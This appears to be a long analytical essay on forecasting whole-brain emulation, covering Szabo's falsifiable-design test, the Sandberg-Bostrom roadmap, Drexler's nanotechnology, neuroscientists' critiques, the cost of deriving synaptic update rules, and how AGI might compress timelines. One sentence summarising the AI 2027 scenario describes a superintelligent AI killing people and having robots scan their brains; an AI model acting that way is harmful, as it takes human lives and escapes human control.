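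By the time he wrote *Falsifiable design* (2007) on his blog Unenumerated, he had come to think that consistency with physical law was far too weak a test, except in computer science and the simplest physics. He turned to patent law for a better one. Patent law requires an invention to be new, non-obvious, useful and enabled. An invention is enabled if an engineer could build it from its description, perhaps with a large budget, but without so much experimenting that the job becomes a research project. No engineer could build a molecular assembler from Drexler's book, so the book fails this requirement, as any design for a distant technology will.

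Patent law accepts a fairly brief description of an invention in software or large-scale mechanics, which it treats as predictable. An inventor must supply much more detail in biology and chemistry, which are less predictable.

Szabo thought the Apollo programme was unusually predictable for its size. Engineers could calculate orbits from well-tested physics, and a Saturn rocket was largely a scaled-up version of rockets like the Redstone, so they could be fairly confident of success well in advance. Most ambitious technologies need new materials or new chemical reactions, and calculations on paper are much less useful for those. Apollo's success is therefore weak evidence that engineers can plan a project that depends on unknown biochemistry.

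Szabo's solution was to relax enablement. The description doesn't have to let an engineer build the machine, but it must be good enough to start a research project. The designers should list every assumption that no laboratory has tested, say where the design is uncertain, and propose experiments that would reduce the uncertainty step by step. Successful experiments should lead towards a working invention, and failed ones should show that the machine as proposed probably can't work. Szabo thought that a design without such a list should not influence important decisions, except in the most predictable fields.

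Phoenix, who was director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, put the burden of proof on scientists, arguing that they should look for specific errors in Drexler's work and, if they found none, say "I don't know" and let engineers try. This is a fair reply to a scientist who declares the idea impossible without checking it. But finding no error in a calculation doesn't show whether an untested reaction will work, and Szabo's requirement addresses that problem better.

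A falsifiable design doesn't produce a date either, since a well-defined experiment can still take five years or fifty. The list does help us revise a forecast, because it sets out in advance which results should make us more or less confident.

### The test applied to emulation

The table shows the main scientific uncertainties that Sandberg and Bostrom listed and the tests they proposed. The last column applies Szabo's distinction between fields.

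| Uncertainty | Proposed test | Is the field predictable? |
|---|---|---|
| Does scale separation occur? | Emulate small parts of a nervous system at several levels of detail and compare them with the originals | No |
| Which level of detail is enough? | Start with the most detailed model possible and simplify it until its behaviour changes noticeably | No |
| Can a scan reveal function? | Scan tissue whose function is already known and see whether it can be deduced from the images | Partly: image analysis is, biochemistry is not |
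| Does reconstruction recover the right network? | Grow artificial neurons in software, slice them virtually and try to reconstruct the known network | Mostly |

They add several uncertainties about the research effort, including which animals to study first, how to get different disciplines to work together, and when the field will look promising enough to attract large investors. No laboratory experiment could settle these questions, and the answers could easily change the date by decades.

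The roadmap includes one case in which evidence had already counted against a simple version of the design. Many synapses are "silent" because they lack AMPA receptors, but they can become active when stimulated. They look the same as active synapses in electron microscope images. Sandberg and Bostrom took this as a sign that such images alone may not reveal function, and suggested labelling the AMPA receptors and imaging them by another method. Szabo's procedure should work this way, with designers changing the plan when evidence counts against a specific assumption.

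Sandberg and Bostrom were less definite about the many other quantities a model needs. One database of neurons from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, recorded 135 electrical properties, 234 geometric ones and 51 genetic ones. In some experiments, models with different densities of ion channels produced the same neural activity, but the combinations that worked were fairly isolated from one another, so a model still needed precise values to perform well. They called estimating such values from images the "hardest and currently least understood issue" in interpreting a scan.

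Much of the remaining uncertainty is biochemical. About 200 kinds of chemicals are involved in changing the strength of synapses, and a database listed about 3,000 proteins associated with human synapses, though many probably aren't involved in processing signals. Nobody knew whether a model could reproduce every form of learning without also simulating which genes are active. By Szabo's standard, the design must describe these parts in the most detail, and the roadmap can't yet do that.

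Sandberg and Bostrom also rated thirteen possible complications by how likely an emulation was to need them and how much trouble they would cause. They thought it very unlikely that an emulation would need quantum computation or a record of the brain's electrical activity at the moment of scanning, but needing either would rule out most or all of the scanning methods then proposed. They thought undiscovered neurotransmitters and neuromodulators, the chemicals that carry or adjust signals between neurons, were very likely to matter but would be only a minor problem.

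That last rating seems too optimistic. At the time, researchers were matching seven or eight receptors a year to the chemicals that activate them, and at that rate they would finish in about 20 years and find perhaps 50 more transmitters. But an emulation also needs a numerical model of what each chemical does, which the same chapter calls "a sizeable challenge". The time needed for that modeling is not easy to forecast, even with a reasonable estimate of how many transmitters remain to be found.

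Some assumptions are hard to test until the work is nearly finished. The roadmap assumes that a computer can reproduce everything functionally relevant in a brain's activity. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that if emulations kept failing for no other apparent reason, that would be some evidence against it. They give good physical reasons for accepting the assumption, so the lack of an early test isn't a serious problem. Szabo, however, wanted projects to discover their fatal flaws before spending most of the money.

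A bigger difficulty is that a failed experiment need not refute the design. If a model behaves wrongly, researchers can move to the next level of detail and try again. Each version is falsifiable, but refuting the whole proposal would require showing that no practical level of detail is enough. This is reasonable for a claim about possibility but a problem for a forecast, because every extra level adds work and we can't tell from the roadmap how many levels researchers will have to try.

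The roadmap therefore passes most of Szabo's test. It identifies the unknowns and proposes experiments for the main scientific questions, which is more than many proposals for future technologies do. It also shows that emulation is unlike Apollo, because the computers, robots and virtual bodies belong to predictable fields but would be useless without answers from unpredictable ones.

### A detailed design that nobody has built

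Molecular nanotechnology shows what can happen to a design after publication. The sixteen chapters of Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) start with the physics of molecules and how heat and radiation damage small machines, then cover bearings, gears, motors, mechanical computers and a complete manufacturing system. In one chapter, Drexler plans backwards from that system to methods available in laboratories, and discusses development time. For the predictable parts of the problem, the book is more like an engineering design than anything in the emulation roadmap.

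*A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) lists the book's main claims, including that machines could assemble a kilogram of products in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours) and that a production system could make the equivalent of itself in the same time.

By 2026, 34 years after the book appeared, nobody had built such a system. Rintamaki divides the work of building one into five steps, and the table shows their status as of spring 2024.

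| Step | Position in spring 2024 |
|---|---|
| Use mechanical force to drive precise chemical reactions | Demonstrated |
| Build a three-dimensional structure this way | Some relevant experiments and theory |
| Build motors | None exist |
| Build assemblers | None exist, and the design is not well understood |
| Make the first object large enough to see | Not reached |

Progress on the first step came fairly early. In 1990 an IBM team used a scanning tunnelling microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials. In 2003 a Japanese group used the tip of an atomic force microscope to pick individual silicon atoms off a surface and put them back. A theoretical study in 2008 proposed a set of tools for building diamond-like structures, but Rintamaki found no published experiments that directly followed it up.

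If we count the five steps equally, the world had covered 20% of the distance, which is in the middle of Hanson's range. But we have no reason to think the steps are equally hard, and dividing only the first step into three would raise the figure to 43% with the same experiments.

Rintamaki is sympathetic to the project and planned to repeat the 2003 experiment. He thought the book's mathematics worked well enough to be interesting, even if the machines would not be as fast or as strong as it suggests. If he is right, some of Drexler's figures were not true lower bounds, although the machines might still be very useful.

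The slow progress has two possible explanations. One is that the chemistry is too hard. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued that atoms would stick to the tool holding them, and that there wasn't room for the tools around a reaction. Drexler replied that experimenters had already placed single atoms, and that a reaction needed far fewer tools than Smalley supposed. Rintamaki thinks Drexler won the argument. Szabo, in the comments on his Unenumerated essay, took a position between them. He thought the design had mostly one big chemical uncertainty, whether such reactions would work as proposed, and that the mechanical and software engineering around it was more predictable.

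The other explanation is that hardly anyone tried. According to Rintamaki, the new American nanotechnology programme spent almost all its money on Smalley's kind of research, nobody funded the roadmap Drexler produced in 2007, and many scientists dismissed the subject as pseudoscience. Researchers have done so few of the relevant experiments that we can't tell how much of the delay is due to chemistry rather than neglect. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found little consensus on whether the technology was feasible, how to develop it, or when it might arrive, if ever.

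Forecasters who knew the design well expected faster progress than has occurred. In 2004 Freitas and Merkle, who both later took part in the 2007 Oxford workshop on emulation, thought an assembler could plausibly be developed in one to two decades. They reported that most estimates ranged from one to four decades. The first range ended in 2024 without an assembler, and the second runs until 2044. Experts can therefore know a design in detail and still be uncertain by decades about when it will be built, though one missed range doesn't show that their judgement was poor.

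Nanotechnology's delay counts against the idea that a careful design will attract the people and money to carry it out. Emulation has a similar weakness, because its workforce is small and its funding is uncertain. The delay doesn't refute the weaker claim that nobody takes centuries to build something they understand, since only 34 years have passed and the first assembler could still appear in 2040. Nanotechnology is also a single case, and people discuss it partly because it is late.

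## The case that the roadmap leaves out its hardest part

Several scientists and philosophers think the design for emulation is so incomplete that we can infer little from its existence about how far off the technology is. The main gap is how to get from a scan to a model that behaves like the original. Sandberg and Bostrom listed this among their uncertainties, but the critics argue that closing the gap is most of the work. Many of the critics wrote in the autumn of 2015, after the New York Times reported on a dying young woman who chose to have her brain frozen. Kenneth Hayworth answered several of them. He is a neuroscientist who develops electron microscopes for brain mapping, and he is president of the Brain Preservation Foundation.

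### Miller on synapses

Kenneth Miller, a theoretical neuroscientist at Columbia University, accepted in the New York Times that uploading is possible in principle. But a connectome gives at best an average strength for each connection, and the real strength keeps changing. Each signal alters it for anything from thousandths of a second to tens of seconds, learning alters it for minutes to years, and the details differ from one synapse to the next. Miller compares using one fixed strength to describing air traffic by the average number of flights between each pair of airports, in a passage that the biologist P. Z. Myers quotes in *We’ll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation*.

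A synapse contains more than 1,000 kinds of protein, and Miller suggests it may need them partly to control how readily it changes. According to current theories of memory, each synapse keeps adjusting this readiness based on its past activity. Without this adjustment, new experiences would quickly overwrite old memories, or the brain would struggle to store new ones. A model therefore needs to include both how strong each synapse is now and how it will respond to further experience. It needs similar detail about dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals. In a passage reprinted in Hot Air's *Will you ever be able to upload your brain?* (2015), Miller adds that a dendrite's response depends on its molecular composition as well as its shape.

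Miller's "wild guess" was that a human connectome would take centuries. The best achievement he could cite was a piece of tissue with 1,700 synapses. His guess looks less plausible now, because researchers have since mapped a whole fly brain, and the McGovern Institute reports an estimate of another 10 to 15 years for a mouse. For uploading itself he suggested "perhaps thousands or even millions of years", as *The feasibility of mind uploading* quotes him. His account of synapses doesn't support a figure that large. It gives good reason to think that the time needed is unknown, but not that it is long. The physicist Richard Jones makes a more modest forecast in *Your mind will not be uploaded*. He expects wiring maps of individual brains in the coming decades, but thinks it very unlikely that anyone now reading his essay will be uploaded.

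The Brain Preservation Foundation replied to Miller that the best models already go far beyond a single fixed strength. The Blue Brain Project's model of a piece of rat cortex includes hundreds of neuron properties, and modellers could add changing synapses, hormones and the chemicals that control sleep and attention if these turn out to matter. But Miller didn't think such things were impossible to model. To add a process to a model, someone has to find its equations and measure its values, and the Foundation had no estimate of how long that would take.

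It made a better point when it argued that the detail an emulation needs depends on what the emulation is for. Some neurons are surrounded by a mesh called a perineuronal net, which may regulate how easily they learn. If a scan failed to capture a person's nets, the builders could substitute ones typical of the species. The person would keep their memories but lose whatever was distinctive about how they learned. Compromises like this reduce what must be read from each brain, although the builders would still need to know how a typical net works.

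### Hendricks on the worm

Michael Hendricks, a neuroscientist, based his argument on the worm *C. elegans*, which he studies and whose connectome has been complete for decades. In an MIT Technology Review article, which *Cryonics and connectomics* (2015) reprints in abridged form, he wrote that "brain activity cannot be inferred from synaptic neuroanatomy". From a synapse on the map, we can tell that one neuron may influence another, but little about how. He also wrote that the technology to preserve and read out the missing features did not exist "even in principle". In *Does Cryonics Offer False Hope?*, Merkle complained that Hendricks gave no references for this.

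*Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article* called the worm a misleading example. The worm is hard to simulate because researchers know too little about how its neurons and synapses behave, but the case for uploading assumes that decades of separate experiments will have supplied that knowledge, after which a scan may be enough. Hayworth's example was the retina, where some output neurons respond to a bright spot with dark surroundings and others to a dark spot with bright surroundings. He thinks a detailed map would show which neurons are which, because textbooks already describe the cells that feed into them.

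Hayworth also pointed out that anyone can copy an artificial neural network by reading its connection weights, even imprecisely. The comparison favours his case too much, because a programmer who copies such a network already has the rules by which it uses those weights.

Hendricks answered that they mostly agreed, but he doubted that learning always changes the wiring. He cited an experiment by Ohno and colleagues in which worms learned to avoid a taste. The worms learned when one form of an insulin receptor moved to a particular set of synapses. Hendricks didn't recall any evidence that the synapses had changed shape, though he thought nobody had checked with an electron microscope.

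Robert McIntyre, who developed a method of preserving brains, thought Hendricks and Hayworth meant different things by "connectome". Hendricks meant a graph of which neurons connect to which, while Hayworth meant everything one could infer from electron microscope images, given complete general knowledge of how each type of neuron works. Hayworth may well be right that a connectome in his sense is enough, but his definition depends on knowledge that the critics say is missing. To set a date for emulation, we would have to know how long that knowledge will take to acquire.

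Hayworth himself does not expect whole-brain emulation soon. He based his reply to Hendricks on what neuroscientists should know by 2100 or 2200. He wrote the same year, in *An argument for the scientific and technical plausibility of mind uploading* (Hayworth, 2015), that anyone promising widespread uploading within a few decades was either mistaken or lying.

Asked about the roadmap in *Ken Hayworth on brain emulation prospects* (Muehlhauser 2014), Hayworth also said that emulation without overall understanding of the brain was technically possible, but he seriously doubted it would happen that way. He expected neuroscientists to understand the brain very well at every level before anyone could emulate a person, and so to know which details to skip. For example, some inhibitory cells in the cortex limit how many other neurons are active at once, and a programmer could impose that limit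 directly without modelling the cells. If he is right, the date of emulation depends on the general progress of neuroscience, which is what Sandberg and Bostrom had hoped to avoid.

### Myers on the moving target

Myers agreed with Miller but thought complexity was only part of the problem. The psychologist Gary Marcus had replied to Miller that what matters is the ratio of complexity to technological progress, and that uploads would very probably arrive within a century or two. He added that two hundred years ago nobody could have imagined sequencing a genome for a thousand dollars. Myers responded that we can read a genome's letters without knowing how they produce a cell. This is a good reply, because connectomics could become just as fast and cheap and we still might not know how a brain's parts behave.

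Myers argued that a brain's molecules and ions change constantly, so anyone copying it would have to freeze it in an instant and record the position and state of every molecule. He added that the chemicals used to preserve tissue destroy the information about proteins and ions. An approximate copy might be worthless, because with the wrong details it could be somebody else's brain or a badly malfunctioning one.

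He overstates the first two problems. Long-term memories can survive a halt in the brain's electrical activity, so an emulation probably doesn't need a record of every ion. Preservation also keeps more of the chemistry than he allows. *Vitrifying the Connectomic Self* (Hayworth, 2018) explains that the fixative glutaraldehyde almost instantly stops a brain's metabolism and links its proteins into a mesh. This holds most of the proteins in place, so technicians might be able to label them later.

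A reader objected that a copy need only resemble the original as closely as people resemble themselves the night before. Myers agreed that there might be some room for error, but he still thought even approximate accuracy was out of reach. The worry about a moving target is more serious for learning, because a preserved brain contains its synapses as they were at death but no record of how they were changing.

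### Mandelbaum on brain chemistry

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, argues that emulation is a less promising route to superintelligence or immortality than its supporters believe. Its great attraction is that builders could copy a mind without understanding it, but Mandelbaum argues that this works only if a fairly coarse description of the brain, such as its wiring, is enough.

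He thinks the chemical evidence counts against that. Serotonin, dopamine and many other neuromodulators can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or silence an entire circuit. In *C. elegans* they affect every neuron and synapse. Drugs can quickly make a person sleepy, excited or delirious, probably without altering the connectome.

Mandelbaum concludes that supporters of emulation have two options. They can accept that consciousness depends on the brain's biological material, which is a question about consciousness rather than timing. Or they can say that the functions that matter lie below the level of the neuron, perhaps far below. Builders would then need to know more and scan more, which would put emulation further away than even sceptics might assume. If emulation required copying every molecule, he thinks it would be infeasible even in the medium to far term. He also worries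 that even intelligent uploads would never do anything on their own if they lacked motivations.

This is strong evidence against using a wiring diagram alone, but Sandberg and Bostrom did not propose that. There are also many levels of detail between a wiring diagram and a map of every molecule. For a neuromodulator that spreads through a whole region, a model might need only one concentration for the region and a few numbers for each type of neuron that responds to it. Mandelbaum gives no reason to expect that a map of every molecule will be needed, but he does give good reasons to include neuromodulators. Zanichelli and colleagues found in 2025 that most models still leave them out.

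### How neurons and synapses change

Much of this dispute is about update rules, which researchers understand less well for slower changes. The table follows the 2026 memo that priced a human brain scan.

| Timescale | What changes | State of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Voltages and spikes | Experiments have supported the equations for decades, but the necessary level of detail is unsettled |
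| Tenths of a second to seconds | A synapse briefly strengthens or weakens (short-term plasticity) | Compact equations exist, and some large models use them |
| Minutes to hours | A synapse changes strength more lastingly (long-term plasticity) | Formulas reproduce particular laboratory experiments but may fail on natural activity |
| Days to weeks | Synapses form and disappear (structural plasticity) | Least understood |

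The standard model of short-term plasticity, by Tsodyks and Markram, shows what a rule of this kind looks like. Let x be the fraction of a synapse's transmitter that is ready for release, u the share of it that a spike releases, and A the synapse's maximum strength. The effect of a spike is then

effect = A × u × x

Suppose u is 0.5 and all the transmitter is ready (x = 1). The first spike has an effect of 0.5A and uses up half the transmitter, so a second spike immediately afterwards has an effect of 0.25A. Over the next second or so, x climbs back towards 1. In the full model u also varies, so some synapses can briefly strengthen with repeated use. To use the rule, a modeller needs values of A, u and the recovery times for each kind of synapse.

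A never changes in this model, and a brain with fixed synapses cannot form lasting memories. Suppose such an emulation meets a stranger who tells it her name. The sound changes which neurons are firing, and the activity may continue for several seconds. Once it dies away and the short-term effects wear off, the model is the same as before in every way that could affect its later behaviour. If the stranger comes back an hour later, the emulation won't recognise her. It would be worse off than Henry Molaison, a patient who could not remember new events after brain surgery but could still learn new skills.

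Adding approximate rules for long-term plasticity would let the emulation learn, but perhaps not as the original would have. People who lose large amounts of brain tissue can sometimes still think and speak, whereas small chemical changes affect learning and mood. Benzodiazepines impair memory formation, some antidepressants alter how people process emotions, and lack of sleep disrupts the storage of the day's memories. The memo suggests that an emulation with slightly wrong rules would gradually come to resemble someone on long-term medication. Such an error could take weeks or months to show, which would make testing slow.

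### The cost of finding the rules

Better scanners alone would not reveal the slow rules. Scanning destroys the tissue, so researchers get only one detailed picture of any synapse. The picture doesn't show how large the synapse was a week earlier, or what signals made it grow. Researchers can repeatedly measure living neurons in a dish, but those neurons don't receive the signals they would in a brain.

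To work out the rules, researchers would need a very large dataset. Each entry would record a neuron's type, its starting state, the inputs it received, the time that passed and its final state. In the method the memo describes, technicians would grow neurons from stem cells for one to three months, stimulate them in a controlled chemical environment, fix them at a chosen moment, then label and image their molecules. Fixing kills the neuron, so each experiment provides only one entry and costs roughly $30 to $100. The total cost depends mainly on how many entries researchers need.

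| Measurements | Approximate cost of a one-year programme |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | $5 million |
| 1 million | $100 million |
| 10 million | $500 million to $1 billion |
| 100 million | $5 billion to $10 billion |
| 10 billion | $500 billion to $1 trillion |

Nobody knows which row applies. Researchers have used about 100 recordings to find how the timing of spikes changes one type of synapse, and 1,000 to 10,000 measurements to fit a detailed model of one signalling pathway. No one has tried to learn the full rules for even one type of neuron.

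The human brain has roughly 100 to 1,000 types of neuron, classified by which genes are active. If researchers can study each type separately, a million measurements would give them at least 1,000 per type. But 1,000 types could form up to a million kinds of connection, and recording each kind 100 times would take 100 million measurements. That would raise the cost from about $100 million to between $5 billion and $10 billion.

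A large government programme could afford even the higher figure, and the lower one is small next to the cost of scanning a human brain. The greater risk is that neurons in a dish follow different rules from neurons in a brain, in which case collecting more entries wouldn't help. Hardly anyone is working on the problem, so there is no record of progress to extrapolate.

Researchers could instead try to calculate the rules from chemistry. Bartol and colleagues simulated about 1,000 molecules in a dendritic spine, one of the small bumps where many of a neuron's synapses sit. Simulating ten seconds of the spine's activity took about ten days on one node of a computer cluster. The memo estimates that a simulation long and detailed enough to replace one laboratory measurement would cost $20,000 to $2 million, even with software adapted to run on graphics processors. Unlike the laboratory measurement,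 it would show the whole course of the change. Better algorithms could make this much cheaper, but we don't know by how much.

### What would make the gap small or large

The gap would be fairly small if all brains share a few rules and those rules leave visible traces. An overview of a neuroscience prize from the Brain Preservation Foundation (2019) describes a tentative consensus that several well-studied kinds of learning share one core mechanism, in which glutamate synapses on dendritic spines grow stronger or weaker. When these synapses strengthen, their structure changes in ways visible under an electron microscope in preserved tissue.

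Hayworth describes an experiment that tested this directly. Researchers gave mice a light-sensitive protein that appeared only in spines that had recently grown, then used a flash of light to shrink those spines. The mice got worse at the task they had just learned, compared with a control task. This is good evidence that the enlarged synapses held at least part of the memory, but it doesn't show what rule determined which synapses would grow.

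Hayworth also expects most ion channel densities to follow from a neuron's type, which its shape reveals. He argues that small errors would often cancel out, because many models of the cortex settle into the same stable patterns despite noise or damage. In a story set in 2098, he imagines technicians adjusting a newly revived emulation until roses are the colour it remembers. Most differences between people may also lie in their wiring rather than their update rules. If so, researchers could work out the rules once and use them for every later emulation.

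The gap would be much larger if neurons often store information in ways that their shape and wiring don't show. Hayworth acknowledges that Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum, may store some of what they learn in their ion channels. He proposes labeling a few important channels before scanning, although he calls the necessary stains the most speculative part of the method.

A few exceptions like this would be manageable, but Schons has warned that a model might need hundreds of molecular labels for each neuron. Current methods can show four to six proteins in one imaging pass. At five per pass, 200 proteins would take 40 passes instead of one. Extra markers could complicate the search for update rules even more. Ten markers that can each be high or low give 1,024 possible starting states, and if their effects interact, researchers may have to test many of the combinations.

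In 2026, the McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, asked six of its researchers about uploading, and they differed over its prospects. Jeffrey Brown said there isn't even a list of all the circuits in the human brain, and that it is unclear how much researchers must know to model one. Catherine Liang also called the necessary level of detail an open question. Alan Jasanoff found it hard to imagine uploading a mind with current knowledge, but added "never say never". Caitlin Lienkaemper mainly doubted whether anyone could measure consciousness in a simulation, and whether uploading is desirable.

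Ila Fiete was more hopeful. She pointed to studies that infer what individual neurons do by combining machine learning with existing knowledge of their circuits. This may not work for a whole brain, because researchers don't know what most of its circuits do.

Davy Deng, who wants to build digital brains of small animals, agrees with Hendricks that the worm's wiring diagram is not enough. He proposes adding the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole worm as it behaves. The worm suits this approach because it is transparent and only a millimetre long, but nobody can yet record every neuron in a mouse.

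## The case that advanced AI will set the date

Most of the estimates so far assume that people will do the remaining research at something like the present pace. Some writers think this leaves out the most important variable, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. If AGI arrives before emulation, AI systems could do most of the remaining research, and the past speed of neuroscience would be a poor guide to how long that will take.

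On this view emulation arrives by whichever of two routes is quicker:

T<sub>emulation</sub> = min(T<sub>people</sub>, T<sub>AGI</sub> + L)

T<sub>people</sub> is the year in which human researchers would achieve whole-brain emulation without AGI, and L is the lag between AGI and the first emulation. The 2026 memo that estimated the cost of a human brain scan says that T<sub>people</sub> is decades away and that L is probably a year or more. Its author also expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. Someone who accepts these estimates should expect emulation to become possible in the 2030s or 2040s, even if human researchers alone would have needed until 2080. The forecast then depends mainly on when AGI arrives, which has little to do with brain research.

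### The schedule after AGI

The memo divides the lag into three stages. It assumes that a superintelligent AI, one far better than any person at intellectual work, has already removed every obstacle that isn't physical.

| Stage | What takes the time | Months if simulations replace most experiments | Months if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derive the update rules | Growing neurons, which need 1 to 3 months to mature before each round of experiments | 3–6 | 6–12 |
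| Validate on a mouse | Scanning at least one brain, running the emulation, comparing it with the animal and correcting mistakes | 2–4 | 2–4 |
| Scan a human brain | Preparing and imaging the tissue, then reconstructing the network | 2–4 | 2–4 |
| Total | | 7–14 | 10–20 |

The stages have to happen mostly in this order, because a mouse emulation can't run without update rules, and a sensible team wouldn't destroy a human brain before the method had worked on a mouse. The memo gives the shortest case as roughly six months, slightly less than the sum of its own stages, and says that more than a year is more realistic. The six-month case requires about $10 billion of equipment, and everything has to work on the first attempt.

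The schedule could easily be too short. A cautious team might want to emulate a monkey before a person, and errors in the slower update rules might take months to appear. Running the emulation faster than real time would reveal those errors sooner. The memo's upper limit for a human emulation is about five times normal speed, and at that speed three months of experience would take 18 days.

Equipment could also cause delays. By the memo's figures, a one-year scan would take 16,000 microscopes, so a three-month scan would take about 64,000. Manufacturers now make a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. The microscopes are fairly simple, and factories could build them while laboratories worked on the update rules, but only if someone ordered them at the start.

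The memo treats AGI and superintelligence almost interchangeably, but the first AGI might be no better at neuroscience than a good neuroscientist. Any years between that AGI and superintelligence would have to be added to the schedule.

### The 2028 date

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a much-discussed scenario, describes how AI might become superintelligent within a few years. In a post to an online discussion group, *Brain uploading by October 2028?*, Clark (2025) reported that uploading becomes an emerging technology in the scenario in April 2028 and an existing one that October.

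The date comes from Clark's account and doesn't appear in the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, in which an American company refuses to slow down. In that ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and brain scanning first appears in mid-2030, when robots scan the brains of people the AI has killed and store the copies. In the other ending, the company stops to build safer systems, and superintelligence arrives in April 2028.

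October 2028 would therefore be ten months after superintelligence in one ending and six months after in the other. Six months is the memo's most optimistic figure, and ten months is possible only if little goes wrong. The reported date isn't absurd for someone who expects superintelligence by then, but it leaves almost no time for failed experiments.

Manufacturing is also a bottleneck in the scenario. AI systems design new robots at superhuman speed, but companies still have to buy equipment and assemble the machines. The scenario suggests that converting a tenth of America's car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. An industry on that scale could probably supply the microscopes, but it couldn't make neurons mature faster.

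The authors were less certain about when the story would start than its title suggests. They chose 2027 because it was their most likely year for AGI, but their medians, as Kokotajlo and Lifland note, ranged from 2028 to 2035. Using the later medians would delay uploading by several years, even if the assumptions about brains stayed the same.

Politics could delay emulation further. Rodriguez and Cox describe a later scenario from the same team, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to hold back superintelligence until 2040. The team offers this as a recommendation, not a forecast. If emulation has to wait for superintelligence, such an agreement could postpone it by a decade or more.

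### Which steps AI can shorten

AI will probably speed up some parts of the work long before others. In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, a participant ranked them from the easiest to accelerate to the hardest:

1. turning microscope images into wiring diagrams, which deep learning began to speed up substantially in 2017
2. modelling the activity of a nervous system from its wiring
3. directing the microscope so that it gathers more information from less imaging
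4. engineering microscopes and machines that prepare and slice tissue
5. planning the mass production of microscopes and keeping them in repair

The last of these might need an AI that could maintain a fleet of robots without human help.

Proofreading, in which people correct the software's tracing of neurons, shows how large the gains from AI can be. Schons reports that checking one mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. Google Research's PATHFINDER reduces this work by a factor of about 80. It uses a neural network trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. The network rejects a proposed join between two fragments if the result doesn't look like a real neuron.

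But an 80-fold gain in one step doesn't make the whole project 80 times faster or cheaper. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the time falls to

1 − p + p/s

of what it was. Suppose proofreading takes 90% of the time and AI makes it 80 times faster. The project then takes about 11% as long as before, a ninefold gain. Even instant proofreading would give only a tenfold gain, because the other 10% of the work would take as long as ever.

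Much of the remaining work is chemistry. To expand tissue for imaging, technicians soak it in a gel, wait for the gel to set, swell it in water, repeat the process and then add fluorescent labels. The memo estimates that each cubic millimetre takes four or five days to prepare and image but needs only about 1.5 to 2.5 hours of handling. Robots could take over the handling, and a bigger laboratory could process more blocks at once, but each block would still need days of soaking and setting.

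An AI that chose the most informative experiments might also need far fewer of them to find the update rules. It might find cheaper ways to simulate the chemistry of a synapse, so that laboratories would have to grow fewer neurons. Simulated measurements still cost far more than real ones, so simulation would have to become much cheaper. The team would also want at least one batch of real neurons to check the simulated rules.

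### Schons's doubt

Schons expects AI to provide "extraordinary acceleration in some places" but doubts that the gains will multiply across a process with dozens of dependent steps. The work requires physical handling of tissue, expensive equipment and practical skills that take years to learn. Research on human brain tissue also raises ethical questions, and a new discovery could add to what a scan must measure. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation, the late 2040s, already takes recent AI progress into account.

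The number of sequential steps in a project limits how much AI can speed it up. Suppose a project has 30 such steps, each with two months of laboratory work that AI can't shorten. It will take five years even if all the thinking is instant. Suppose also that each step has a 90% chance of working on each attempt. If the team notices every failure immediately and repeats the step, the project will take about five and a half years on average. If failures show up only when the finished emulation misbehaves, only about 4% of complete runs will succeed.

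Schons and the memo therefore disagree less than their dates suggest. The memo accepts Schons's argument for the years before AGI. After AGI, it allows for two to four batches of neurons and a few attempts at a mouse, while Schons's description of the field suggests many more rounds of physical work. Nobody has run the whole process on any animal, so we don't know how many rounds it takes.

Faster thinking could also move the bottleneck to the laboratory. Suppose AI lets a team come up with ten times as many hypotheses, but the team can still test only as many as before. The project will speed up only if AI also chooses better experiments or runs more of them. A superintelligent system with its own automated laboratories might do both, so this argument is stronger for the years before AGI than for the years after it.

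### The 2023 workshop and Davidad's plan

Some researchers have tried to plan for much faster progress. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes a meeting of about thirty people near Oxford in May 2023. Many people had recently come to expect AGI sooner, and the organisers wanted to know whether a concerted effort could speed up emulation too. They hoped that software based on human brains would share human values, making the first powerful AI systems less likely to be dangerous.

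The boldest proposal came from the brain preservation researcher Robert McIntyre, who discussed uploading a human brain within five years of the workshop, by May 2028. The scan would take a year and cost less than $100 million. Transformers, the neural networks behind modern language models, would learn how the brain's structure relates to its function. By 2026 nobody had completed the wiring diagram of a mouse brain, and the memo's estimate for imaging a human brain with improved microscopes was about $4 billion, so McIntyre's schedule now looks very unlikely unless progress suddenly speeds up.

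David Dalrymple, an AI researcher known online as davidad, had a more detailed plan. He thought it might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. Foresight Institute summarises his talk, and the later online discussion fills in some of the steps:

1. Grow organoids, small pieces of human brain tissue made from stem cells, and record their neurons while they are alive.
2. Expand the same tissue, label the receptors at its synapses and image it.
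3. Train an AI to predict the recorded activity from the images, and test it on slices of human brain as well.
4. Slice a whole preserved brain automatically, image the pieces on many microscopes in parallel, and let the AI fill in the values that the model needs.

The plan addresses the problem of interpreting scans. If an AI could learn how each kind of synapse behaves from enough pairs of recordings and scans, researchers wouldn't need to work it out by hand. Organoids are small enough to record and then scan in full, so a team could repeat both steps many times.

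The last step would take an enormous amount of imaging. Expanding a brain of 1,400 cubic centimetres elevenfold in each direction gives about 1.9 cubic metres of material. One microscope images about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second, so finishing in ten years would take some 600,000 microscopes, costing about $120 billion. A participant pointed out that mass production would lower the price. Powerful X-ray sources might image the same material for about $3 billion, but they can distinguish very few molecular labels, so this would work only if enough of the synapses' chemistry could be inferred from their size and shape.

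Participants in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* thought labelling was a likely point of failure. One was about 70% confident that the proteins in neurons' membranes would be a blocker. Technicians could label these proteins in several rounds, but repeatedly washing out the old labels might damage the tissue.

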